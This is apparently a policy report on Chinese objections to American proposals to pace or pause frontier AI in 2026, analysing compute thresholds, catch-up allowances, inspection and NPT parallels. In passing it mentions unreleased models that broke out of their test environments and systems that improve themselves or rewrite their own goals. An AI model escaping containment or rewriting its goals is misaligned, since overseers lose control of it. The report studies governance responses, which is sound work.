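# Design features that could answer Chinese objections to international AI limits

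## The objection and the proposals it is aimed at

In 2026 several leading American AI companies proposed slowing the advance of frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability at the time. Chinese officials, state media and many scholars replied that a slowdown on American terms would keep China in second place. Their objection matters because the United States and China build most of the strongest models, so a limit that either country refuses would have little effect.

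To answer the objection, negotiators can write a limit so that it applies to the leading developer first, or give inspectors the same rights in both countries. They can put a United Nations body in charge instead of an American-led one, share access to frontier models, or set a date on which the restrictions lapse. Each feature answers a different part of the objection and requires the leader to give something up.

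### The ladder and the nuclear bargain

In *The National System of Political Economy* (1841), the German economist Friedrich List argued that Britain had built up its industry behind tariffs and shipping laws and then preached free trade to countries that had not yet done the same. He compared this to a climber who reaches the top and kicks away the ladder so that nobody can follow. Ha-Joon Chang, an economist then at Cambridge, revived the image in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), which argues that rich countries press poorer ones to give up the same kinds of tariffs and subsidies that had made the rich countries rich. In AI, the ladder-kicking objection is that a leader, after its own rise, proposes limits on large training runs, advanced chips, and learning from its models in order to stop followers from rising.

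The comparison is not exact, because people who want to limit frontier AI say it endangers everyone, including their own countries. The free traders List criticized made no such claim about tariffs. The danger from AI may be real even where a limit benefits the people proposing it.

The objection has force because an existing treaty already works somewhat in this way. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, five countries count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member renounces nuclear weapons and accepts international inspection of its civil nuclear material. In exchange it receives two promises. Article IV affirms its right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment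 and knowledge. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. More than half a century later, all five still have their arsenals, and India, which never joined, has long called the treaty discriminatory.

China has both benefited from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and opposed it. It tested its first bomb in October 1964, a little over two years before the treaty's cut-off, so it is one of the five states the treaty privileges. But the Chinese government denounced the treaty in the 1960s as an arrangement between the superpowers, and it joined only in 1992. It has more reason than most governments to know that a cut-off date favours the states that have already met the threshold.

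### What the American companies proposed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *When AI Builds Itself* on 4 June 2026. The company was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human involvement. Two weeks later, five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai summarised and criticised its proposal for a pause in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). By their account, the pause came with strict conditions. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, on the same terms, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. A laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind and achieve little. In the sentence they quote, Anthropic thought the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier,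 which is milder than an appeal to stop.

This was the closest of the year's proposals to a deal between equals, because nobody would stop unless the others did. It did not persuade the Fudan researchers. They noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, at a valuation of 965 billion dollars, three days before the proposal, and released two new models five days after it. They also found Anthropic's willingness to slow its own work vague. Citing analysts, they added that a pause would raise the barriers for new entrants and so prolong Anthropic's advantage. This is also a ladder complaint, though the barriers would affect American start-ups as well as Chinese laboratories.

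Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for pacing, or deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. Amodei laid out three steps, which he said need not come strictly in order. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the proposal.

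Amodei paired these proposals with a tougher policy on China. He supported tighter restrictions on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he also supported measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. He reasoned that democracies can slow down only if nobody is close behind them. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as writing that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". That closely fits List's description of the climber, although Amodei gives safety as his reason.

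In a sequel published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed American legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that under the proposal, government could block models that testers judged unsafe, and developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

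Amodei described the third step of his plan as seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), he urged Congress to pass three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment and wanted to block remote Chinese use of data centres. Chinese companies would therefore face these foreign-policy restrictions, while the speed limit would bind companies under American law.

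On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Its first principle is an evolving limit on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. Its second is that developers should show adequate safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold. To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. The essay does not mention China, and read literally, its limit would apply to anyone who reached it. That makes it easier to reconcile with the Chinese complaint than Amodei's plan. But the essay names no parties to the limit and no body to enforce it, so the proposal is still a long way from an international agreement.

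### The Chinese replies of September 2026

The replies answer Amodei's first essay. The state-backed Global Times called it a Cold War playbook within a day or so, as Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reported. Mint quoted the central charge of the newspaper's editorial, that Amodei wanted to curb China's development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude China from global AI governance. Its writers also argued on safety grounds that cutting China out of AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control of the technology.

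Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about the calls to slow down on Monday 14 September. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interests, and he called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development. In the remarks the newspapers carried, he did not say whether Beijing would accept a limit or what terms it would want.

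State-owned China Daily published an editorial the same day. *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, summarizes it. The editorial writers called the position of Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and likened the three companies to a club that drafts its membership rules before it announces the guest list. They wrote that a safety framework without China "is not quite global". But they also wrote that the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, and named the AI-safety dialogue planned for later that month as an opportunity.

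Also on 14 September, Chinese standards officials issued an updated AI safety framework, drafted under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. They wrote that AI was showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, and that its speed might exceed what people can anticipate and control. Two days earlier, Amodei had given the same reason for slowing down. The September dispute was therefore more about who would bear the burden of addressing the danger than about whether it exists.

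The Global Times also quoted several experts. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reported on 16 September that Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, thought American firms had grown nervous as they watched Chinese models improve. Ma doubted that any slowdown would happen: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the safety talk a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, of the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, blamed zero-sum thinking, in which Americans assume that others will do to them what they would do to others. He also said that no country could handle AI's challenges alone and that the major economies needed to coordinate.

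These three men work on telecoms and trade, and a state newspaper chose them, so it is uncertain how much their comments reveal about policy. None of them discusses a specific design. Ma did not address a slowdown that inspectors could confirm, and Li did not say whether he would still see a rule as an excuse if it stopped the Americans first.

"Ladder" is an analyst's label for the complaint. Some Chinese commentator may well have used the word about AI, but Guo, the three experts and the Fudan researchers use other words, as do the passages that foreign reporters quoted from the two editorials. Xin Qiang, deputy director of Fudan's Center for American Studies, comes closest in substance. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports his warning that nobody should use AI governance to "lock in existing technological advantages" or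 to hold other countries back. The nearest wording from an official is older and concerns chips. When the Biden administration announced new export rules in January 2025, Guo said their real purpose was to deprive developing countries, including China, of the right to make their own progress, according to *AI is humanity’s common asset* (Global Times, 2025).

### Five complaints inside one objection

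Much of what the Chinese commentators wrote in September is about American motives. They say the Americans are anxious, protecting their investments, or defending hegemony. No treaty clause can settle those charges. But the commentators also made claims about what a limit would do to China, whatever the intent behind it, and a treaty's drafters can address those. There are five such claims, and Chinese commentators have pressed some harder than others.

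The simplest objection is that if everyone slows down together under a limit, whoever was ahead stays ahead. Xin raised it in the remark about locking in advantages, and Ma did in the gibe about leaders who want everyone else to slow down. Some Americans concede the point. The legal scholar Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, starts from the premise that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. The design feature that answers this objection is a threshold that binds the leading developer first.

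A related worry is that only one side would be checked. Chinese commentators have mostly expressed this as disbelief that Americans would comply. Ma expects American firms to keep going. The Fudan researchers noted that companies can announce a slowdown and carry on in private, and that much frontier work is moving onto classified American military networks that outsiders cannot inspect. Neither Ma nor the researchers explicitly complained of one-sided inspection, but that complaint would follow directly if China opened its data centres to inspectors while those networks stayed closed. Reciprocal verification, which gives each side the same rights to check the other, is meant to prevent this.

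Both state newspapers objected to who would write the rules, China Daily in its reference to a club and the Global Times in its reference to "regulatory monopolies". Their objection had some basis. In Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards among themselves, and coordination with authoritarian governments is a separate step. In a May 2026 paper on what the world might look like in 2028, Anthropic had described a favourable scenario in which America defends its advantage in computing power and democracies set the rules and norms. The company added that in this scenario it would also be most likely to engage successfully with China on safety. A Chinese official could fairly conclude from this that talks come after the contest has been decided. The usual reply is to propose moving the rule-making to a United Nations body.

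The fourth complaint is that followers lose access to the technology. It began before the pacing debate, with American export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment sold to China. Guo expressed this grievance in January 2025, and Amodei's demands on distillation and remote computing add to it. The NPT at least offered peaceful nuclear technology in return for restraint. Under the American proposals of 2026, the United States would ask for restraint, or impose it, and also withhold the chips. Shared access to frontier models would be a rough counterpart to Article IV of the NPT.

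The fifth and least explicit fear is that a restriction will never end. Nobody in the September replies asked for an expiry date, so this fear rests on the text of the proposals and on precedent. OpenAI would let its limits evolve as confidence grows, but it gives no date and does not say who would judge that confidence. Amodei's waiting period is short for any single model, but it would apply to each new one. The disarmament talks under Article VI have gone on for decades. A sunset clause, which ends an obligation on a set date unless the parties renew it, could address this fear.

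A proposal can answer one complaint without answering the other. A limit that stopped the leading American developer first and let Chinese developers catch up would not change who had written it. A scheme run by a United Nations body could still leave China permanently in second place.

### How large the gap is

How much a freeze would cost China depends on how far behind it is, and the published measures disagree.

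The smallest figure comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the index put the best American model in March, Claude Opus 4.6, 39 points or 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed 2.0. Qi repeated the percentage in the Global Times as proof that American anxiety has a cause. Earlier editions of the index took this comparison from Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers and each model earns a rating like a chess player's. If the 39 points are ratings of that sort, users would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. Such a scale has no natural zero, so the 2.7 per cent does not measure how much more capable the American model is. Users' votes on everyday questions are also a poor guide to how models perform on the long technical tasks that worry safety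 researchers.

The gap looks more solid when measured in time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months across dozens of tests, and quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, as putting it at six to nine. Amodei wrote in his November essay, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. These estimates agree fairly well, and a six-week delay is a noticeable part of a lead that size.

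On a third measure, computing power, the United States is far ahead. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* describes American infrastructure as ten to a hundred times larger than China's; 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at roughly 16. In January 2026 the heads of several Chinese laboratories said publicly that they did not expect to overtake their American rivals soon. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20 per cent, according to the same article. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI thought the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu of Tencent considered three to five years realistic for catching up, with the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main obstacle. One analyst in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) suspected that the laboratory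 heads were sounding gloomy to lobby Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

China has a sixteenth of the United States' computing power but is only about half a year behind in AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that Chinese laboratories benefit from following American ones, much as a cyclist meets less wind when riding behind the leader. They distil American models, reuse efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven, and read about what worked. Without that help, on its estimate, China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

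If the estimate is even roughly right, it changes the first of the five complaints. A follower who depends on the leader's progress slows down when the leader does, so an American slowdown could preserve the ranking without any rule that mentions China. ChinaTalk argues that limits on inputs such as computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that longer delays before public release might even widen it. The article is meant to reassure Americans that they can safely regulate alone, but someone in Xin's position would read it as confirmation that limits can keep China behind.

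### Endorsed, conditional, rejected, unknown

Chinese reactions to American proposals are easy to mistake for stronger support or opposition than they express, so this report uses four labels for the response to each design feature. A feature is *endorsed* if a named Chinese expert or official has spoken in favour of it specifically, not just of cooperation or safety in general. It is *endorsed with conditions* if that support depends on something else, such as an end to chip controls. It is *rejected* if someone has turned down the feature itself, not just a package that contained it. The label is *no statement found* if a search turned up none of these, which is evidence of neither consent nor refusal.

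By that standard, the September replies settle very little. The two newspapers rejected a package that tied pacing to tighter chip controls. China Daily demanded a framework that includes China, which suggests a preference for shared rule-making, but the passages Bloomberg quoted do not mention the United Nations. Guo's reported remarks of 14 September do not address thresholds, inspection, shared models or expiry dates.

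## Thresholds that bind the leading developer first

A rule that stops every developer on the same day leaves the leader ahead. Drafters can avoid this, but only with some of the proposed thresholds. Most of the proposals set the threshold in terms of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They differ in how high they set the threshold and in whether it is fixed or moves with the most advanced model.

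In a hypothetical example, the leading developer's largest training run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The follower's largest run used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth as much, and the compute it uses for its largest run quadruples each year.

| Rule | Who stops first | Resulting ranking in the hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute cap at 10²⁴ FLOP | Both at once | New models are equally small; old models keep their order |
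| Freeze at each developer's present level | Both at once | The leader stays ahead tenfold |
| Freeze at the leader's level, with a catch-up allowance | The leader | A tie after about 1.7 years |
| Frontier-indexed threshold | The leader, if the rule is strictest at the top | A tie or a lasting gap, depending on how fast the index rises |

### An absolute cap

An absolute cap sets the same limit for everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text around such a cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability. They propose that the United States and China lead the coalition that enforces the halt.

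The draft agreement bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. The limit for post-training, the further training of a finished model, is 10²³ FLOP. The draft counts all additional training of models that predate the agreement as post-training, because otherwise a developer could keep improving its best old model without starting a new one.

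The cap is lower than the training compute developers already use. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Everyone would therefore have to cut back at once, the leader most of all. In the hypothetical case, the leader's next run must be at least 500 times smaller than its last, and the follower's at least 50 times smaller. One drawback Scher and colleagues list is that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

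That concession is only partly right on the draft's own terms. The draft lets people go on using existing models, so the leader would keep the model it trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the follower could not do an equally large run without breaking the cap. Better algorithms might eventually let the follower match that model with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and at that rate a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match the leader's old model in between five and six years. But their draft also restricts research into such algorithms, because that research would make the cap useless. The follower would lose this slow route to parity, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades. To answer the Chinese objection fully, an absolute cap would have to make the leader retire its strongest models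 or let the follower use them.

China would have an equal say over the threshold, though. The United States and China would begin as the only members of the council that governs the agreement, and either could veto a change to the threshold. The head of the technical staff could change it alone in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as precedent for a cap below existing levels. It is an awkward precedent for persuading Beijing, because the treaty allowed Japan only three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Tokyo gave notice that it would leave. A flat cap would at least avoid ranking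 countries by law, as unequal quotas do.

### Freezing developers where they stand

Under the second rule, each developer may repeat its largest past run but not exceed it. Every developer stops increasing its run size on the same day, nobody retires a model, and the tenfold ratio in the example lasts as long as the rule does. Xin Qiang warned about this outcome when he spoke of locking in existing advantages.

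The rule sets each company's limit from its own records, so no official has to decide which model in the world is the most advanced. It also burdens the leader less than the other rules do, which would help it pass an American legislature. But it rewards companies that finish a large run just before the cut-off, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rewarded countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. If negotiators announced the date in advance, every laboratory with enough chips would have reason to train a huge model before it.

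### A ceiling at the leader's level

A catch-up allowance removes the main unfairness by letting followers continue until they reach the level at which the leader stopped. Treaties have treated latecomers differently before. The Montreal Protocol, for example, gave developing countries extra years to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

How long the follower takes to catch up depends on the size of the gap and the follower's rate of growth. In the example, the gap is a factor of ten, and the follower's largest run grows fourfold each year. The follower closes the gap after *t* years, where 4ᵗ = 10, so *t* = ln 10 / ln 4, or about 1.7 years.

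Better algorithms can shorten the wait, because they let the follower get more capability from each operation. If algorithms improve threefold a year and compute grows fourfold, the follower's effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Chip controls lengthen the wait by slowing the growth in compute.

| Yearly growth in the follower's compute | Yearly gain from its algorithms | Time to draw level |
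|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | None | 1.7 years |
| Fourfold | Threefold | 0.9 years |
| Twofold (tighter chip controls) | None | 3.3 years |
| Twofold (tighter chip controls) | Threefold | 1.3 years |
| None (no new chips at all) | Threefold | 2.1 years |

The rows with algorithmic gains assume that the leader's capability stands still, which a ceiling on FLOP alone would not ensure. The leader could train again with the same compute and newer methods, so that both developers' algorithms improved at the same pace. The follower would then need the full 1.7 years to catch up, and by that time both would have models equivalent to about six times the compute allowed by the ceiling. To stop the leader's progress, an agreement would therefore have to limit capability or research as well as compute.

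The threefold figure may also overstate how fast a follower would progress, because it comes from years when the leaders were pushing ahead and others could learn from them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would be twice as far behind without American help, so their progress might slow once the leader stops. In one model, a paused leader stays ahead for longer than its raw lead suggests. But a single invention could let the follower catch up quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. If the follower alone made a discovery of that size, it would catch up in about three months.

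For China, the chip rows matter most. A right to catch up is of little use to a developer that cannot buy the chips, and the Americans who want to slow down mostly want to tighten chip export controls at the same time. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei, in his September essay, asked Washington to act against chip smuggling as well as sales. *'Beyond our control'*, in The Business Times, reported that by the end of November lawmakers were negotiating to put the three export bills he supports into defence legislation that had to pass before the end of 2026. In the example, cutting the follower's growth rate from fourfold to twofold doubles the time to a tie. American negotiators could offer to relax the controls in step with the leader's stop, but they would give up the tool that makes stopping feel safe to them.

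The allowance also leaves open whether the leader's present level is safe for everyone to reach. Some advocates of a pause have borrowed the idea of breakout time, the time a country would need to get enough material for a bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep that time to at least a year. For AI, the ceiling would be low enough that a skilled and well-funded team starting from it would still need a set period, perhaps two to three years, to build a gravely dangerous system, such as one that improves itself without human help or lets its users release a deadly new virus. The margin is wide because AI systems now help to build their successors, which makes the last stretch of development faster and harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority in charge would lower the ceiling.

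A breakout rule can be much harsher on the leader than a freeze at its present level. If the strongest existing models are already within two years of serious danger, their owners would have to delete them, and one version of the plan would start with GPT-6 and Anthropic's best models. Deletion cannot set the world back further than the strongest models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are free to download, and Chinese companies have released many of those. A strict breakout rule could so bring the American leaders down to roughly the Chinese level on the first day. That would answer the complaint about ranking more completely than any other rule here, and American companies would fight it hardest for the same reason.

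If the leader's level is dangerous enough to justify stopping, a catch-up allowance adds to the danger by letting a second developer reach it. Either side might also break its commitment. The follower has to stop just as it catches up, when the leader no longer has the advantage that might have held the follower to its promise. Chinese negotiators would worry instead that the leader might resume training before the follower catches up, for example in the nineteenth month of a twenty-month wait.

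Even if a Chinese model matched the leading American one, the United States would keep an advantage. The Business Times quotes Amodei as writing in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A rule that stopped only the leading developer would let the other American companies reach the ceiling some months before Chinese ones. The United States would also still have far more computing power to run the models the rule allowed.

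### A threshold that moves with the frontier

A frontier-indexed threshold moves with the size of the largest existing model instead of staying at a fixed number. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecasting paper, describes one way to set it. At the start of each period of, say, three months, a regulator records the size of the largest existing model. The rule then covers any model trained during that period that exceeds this size or comes within a chosen distance of it. The paper considers distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, which would cover models down to about a third, a tenth and a thirtieth of that size.

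The distance chosen determines which developers the rule covers. In the example, the narrowest band begins at about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and covers only the leader. The middle band begins at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, exactly the follower's level. The widest band covers both developers.

In the forecasting paper, these thresholds trigger duties to report and disclose but don't require anyone to stop. Simply turning them into a ban would be a mistake. If regulators banned every run within a factor of ten of the largest model, the leader would keep that model and nobody else could train one more than a tenth its size, so a rule that appeared to target the frontier would protect the leader. An indexed limit binds the leader first only if the heaviest duty falls at the very top and lightens further down. Amodei's waiting period for using a new model to build its successor partly does this, but it would apply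 to every American company and leave the export controls in place.

An indexed limit could also slow the leader without stopping it. Regulators could let the size of the world's largest training run grow by no more than a set factor each year and leave followers unrestricted below that limit. If they allowed the leader to double its largest run annually, the follower in the example would catch up in about 3.3 years. If they allowed a threefold increase, it would need eight years. If they allowed a fourfold increase, which is the follower's own rate, it would never catch up. A small change in the permitted rate therefore determines whether the rule ends the leader's advantage or preserves it, so a Chinese negotiator would have to examine that rate first.

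Without such a limit on growth, each new record the leader sets raises the threshold, so the leader in effect authorizes its own further training. Drafters can prevent this by fixing the reference model as of a certain date, but that turns the rule back into a ceiling at the leader's level.

### Finding the frontier

All four rules are easier to define in FLOP than by capability, but FLOP are a poor guide to capability. The United States has perhaps sixteen times China's computing power, yet Chinese models trail by only about half a year. A ceiling on compute could therefore allow Chinese developers years of growth when their models are only months behind. American negotiators would see that as a way for China to overtake, while Chinese negotiators might see a ceiling on capability as a way to stop China's developers early.

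Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability too, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Tests after training come too late if the model's existence is itself the danger. The researchers also acknowledge early signs that developers can improve results by using more compute when a model answers, which a limit on training runs does not restrict. They chose FLOP because it is relatively easy to define and measure. That is a good reason to use it as a trigger for closer inspection, but a weaker reason to use it to judge who has caught up with whom.

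A catch-up rule also requires someone to certify how capable the leading model is. That model may be unreleased, and several of the most alarming incidents of 2026 involved unreleased internal models. The leader would gain by understating its level, while the follower would gain by exaggerating it. A lower ceiling would hold the follower further back and let the leader keep using its better model in private. The certifier would need access to the leader's unreleased work and the trust of both governments. Freezing each developer at its own level would not require such a certifier, though officials would still have to check each company's records.

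### "The Chinese won't pause"

The main American objection is that China would not stop. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei's essay, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A week later, according to Qi, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. A leader-first rule makes the objection stronger, because a catch-up allowance would let China continue development for a year or more.

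The United States has also refused. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that on 14 September, the day Guo Jiakun spoke in Beijing of fearmongering, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needs is a strong and smart president. Each government could cite the other's refusal to justify its own.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, replies that Bessent's claim depends on a prediction about Beijing and that Chinese cooperation might change the calculation, though it admits that cooperation might make no difference. It also argues that the Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, which an AI out of control could threaten. The think tank supposes that the Party trusts its hold over Chinese laboratories but fears that an American company will rush out a dangerous model under pressure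 from investors. If so, Beijing would benefit from an American stop whoever was ahead. China would then have a reason to welcome a rule that binds the leader first, but much less reason to stop once it had caught up.

Others think the United States does not need China's agreement. *America First*, a Substack essay, argues much as ChinaTalk does that if Chinese laboratories depend on distilling American models, slowing those models would also slow the Chinese ones, without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and recommends better measurement of how much of each Chinese release derives from American models. Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic, and expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up around six months into an American pause.

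The two views differ over how fast a follower would advance without a leader ahead of it. The six-month figure is close to the current time gap, so it is consistent with the follower keeping its present pace. *America First* predicts that the follower would slow down. Evidence that Chinese laboratories learn from American models supports at least part of that prediction, but the essay also acknowledges that Chinese teams have pioneered techniques that American laboratories now use.

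In the example, a leader that stops alone loses little at first. After six months the follower has narrowed the gap from tenfold to fivefold, and the leader can still resume while ahead. The United States could therefore stop first for a short, announced period and see whether China would accept a ceiling. But Beijing might consider an American pause a weak promise, because Washington could end it while still ahead.

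One form of unilateral slowdown would confirm the Chinese objection. *America First* points out that companies could slow their public releases much more than their internal work, and so keep their lead. This would do little for safety, because it would not affect the unreleased models that broke out of their test environments in the summer.

### The largest arsenals first

China has argued for leader-first limits on nuclear weapons for more than forty years. At a United Nations special session on disarmament in 1982, it proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, improving and making nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals by half, after which the other nuclear states would join the reductions. Later Chinese statements dropped the demand for a 50 percent cut but still called for the largest arsenals to be reduced first. China's 2010 defence white paper said that the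 countries with the largest nuclear arsenals bear a special and primary responsibility for disarmament and should make drastic, verifiable and legally binding cuts. It added that other nuclear states should join multilateral talks when conditions are right.

China used the argument when the first Trump administration pressed it to join arms-control talks with Russia. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Foreign Ministry, said China would gladly take part the next day if the United States cut its nuclear arsenal to China's level. The United States had well over ten times as many warheads, so he was in effect refusing.

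In 1982 China asked the leaders to move first and substantially, but it would have joined while still far behind them. Fu, by contrast, asked for parity in 2020. An AI threshold could meet the 1982 condition with a pause or a deep cut by the leader. Meeting Fu's condition would require something like the full catch-up allowance or a strict breakout rule.

The nuclear record also gives Americans grounds for caution. By outside estimates, China's stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, while its stated position was that the duty to disarm fell on others. The 2010 white paper does not specify how large a cut would be enough for China to join, and when Fu named parity as the condition ten years later, he could expect Washington to refuse. A catch-up allowance would at least specify in the agreement the point at which China joins.

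The closest Chinese statement on AI came in a post by the state broadcaster, China Central Television, around the beginning of September 2026. Many observers took the post, which the Center for American Progress quotes in translation, as Beijing's conditions for the coming talks. It calls for distinguishing real security threats from mere technological competition, and says that if the United States wants to discuss rules, "it must first prove that the rules are equally effective against its own companies". Before asking China to restrict model releases and disclose risks, the post says, Washington should investigate its own companies, submit them to outside audits and make public how their "identification mechanisms" work.

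This resembles the nuclear position in who must act first, but the quoted passages do not mention nuclear weapons. It concerns audits and disclosure, sets no limit on training, and does not promise that China would follow once the Americans had gone first. None of the Chinese experts who have argued about the pace of AI this autumn draws the nuclear parallel in their reported remarks. It is unclear whether a Chinese arms-control specialist has drawn it elsewhere.

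The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met most of the demand. American officials held back or restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI while exempting Chinese models with downloadable weights from the same framework. An Illinois law will also require independent audits from January 2028. That is a fair reply to the charge that the rules spare American companies. But the federal framework was secret, as the think tank itself complains, so it cannot serve as proof to Beijing.

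### Chinese experts on speed and limits

Some Chinese experts once supported a limit at the leader's level. In March 2023 an open letter signed by Elon Musk and many researchers asked all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest and strongest model, so laboratories behind it could keep going until they reached the same level. South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* reported that several experts in mainland China and Hong Kong supported the call on safety and ethical grounds because they thought progress was "too fast". The article does not suggest that the chance for followers to catch up influenced them, and six months would have been too short for most Chinese laboratories to use it.

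By September 2026 the more prominent voices wanted to go faster. Stan (2026) reported in *‘Speed up their pace’* that Eric Xu of Huawei thought Chinese laboratories could not yet perceive the risks that American ones described, and should therefore build more quickly. A catch-up allowance would fit the first half of that argument well, because it would let Chinese developers reach the level at which the risks appear. Xu rejected a slowdown for Chinese laboratories, but his reported remarks do not establish whether he would accept a stop once they had reached that level.

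The fullest Chinese discussion of limits took place at a forum on AI cooperation and governance in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Amodei and Altman published their new essays. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore co-hosted it, according to the Xinhua news agency (谢, 2026, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*). The speakers' remarks on the slowdown come from a South China Morning Post report. Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relayed it in English, and 72news.ru (2026), in *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ*, relayed it in Russian via the TASS news agency. The two versions agree on the main points.

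Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. "Development is paramount," he said, and regulators should not hold back progress because of any single worry. But he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

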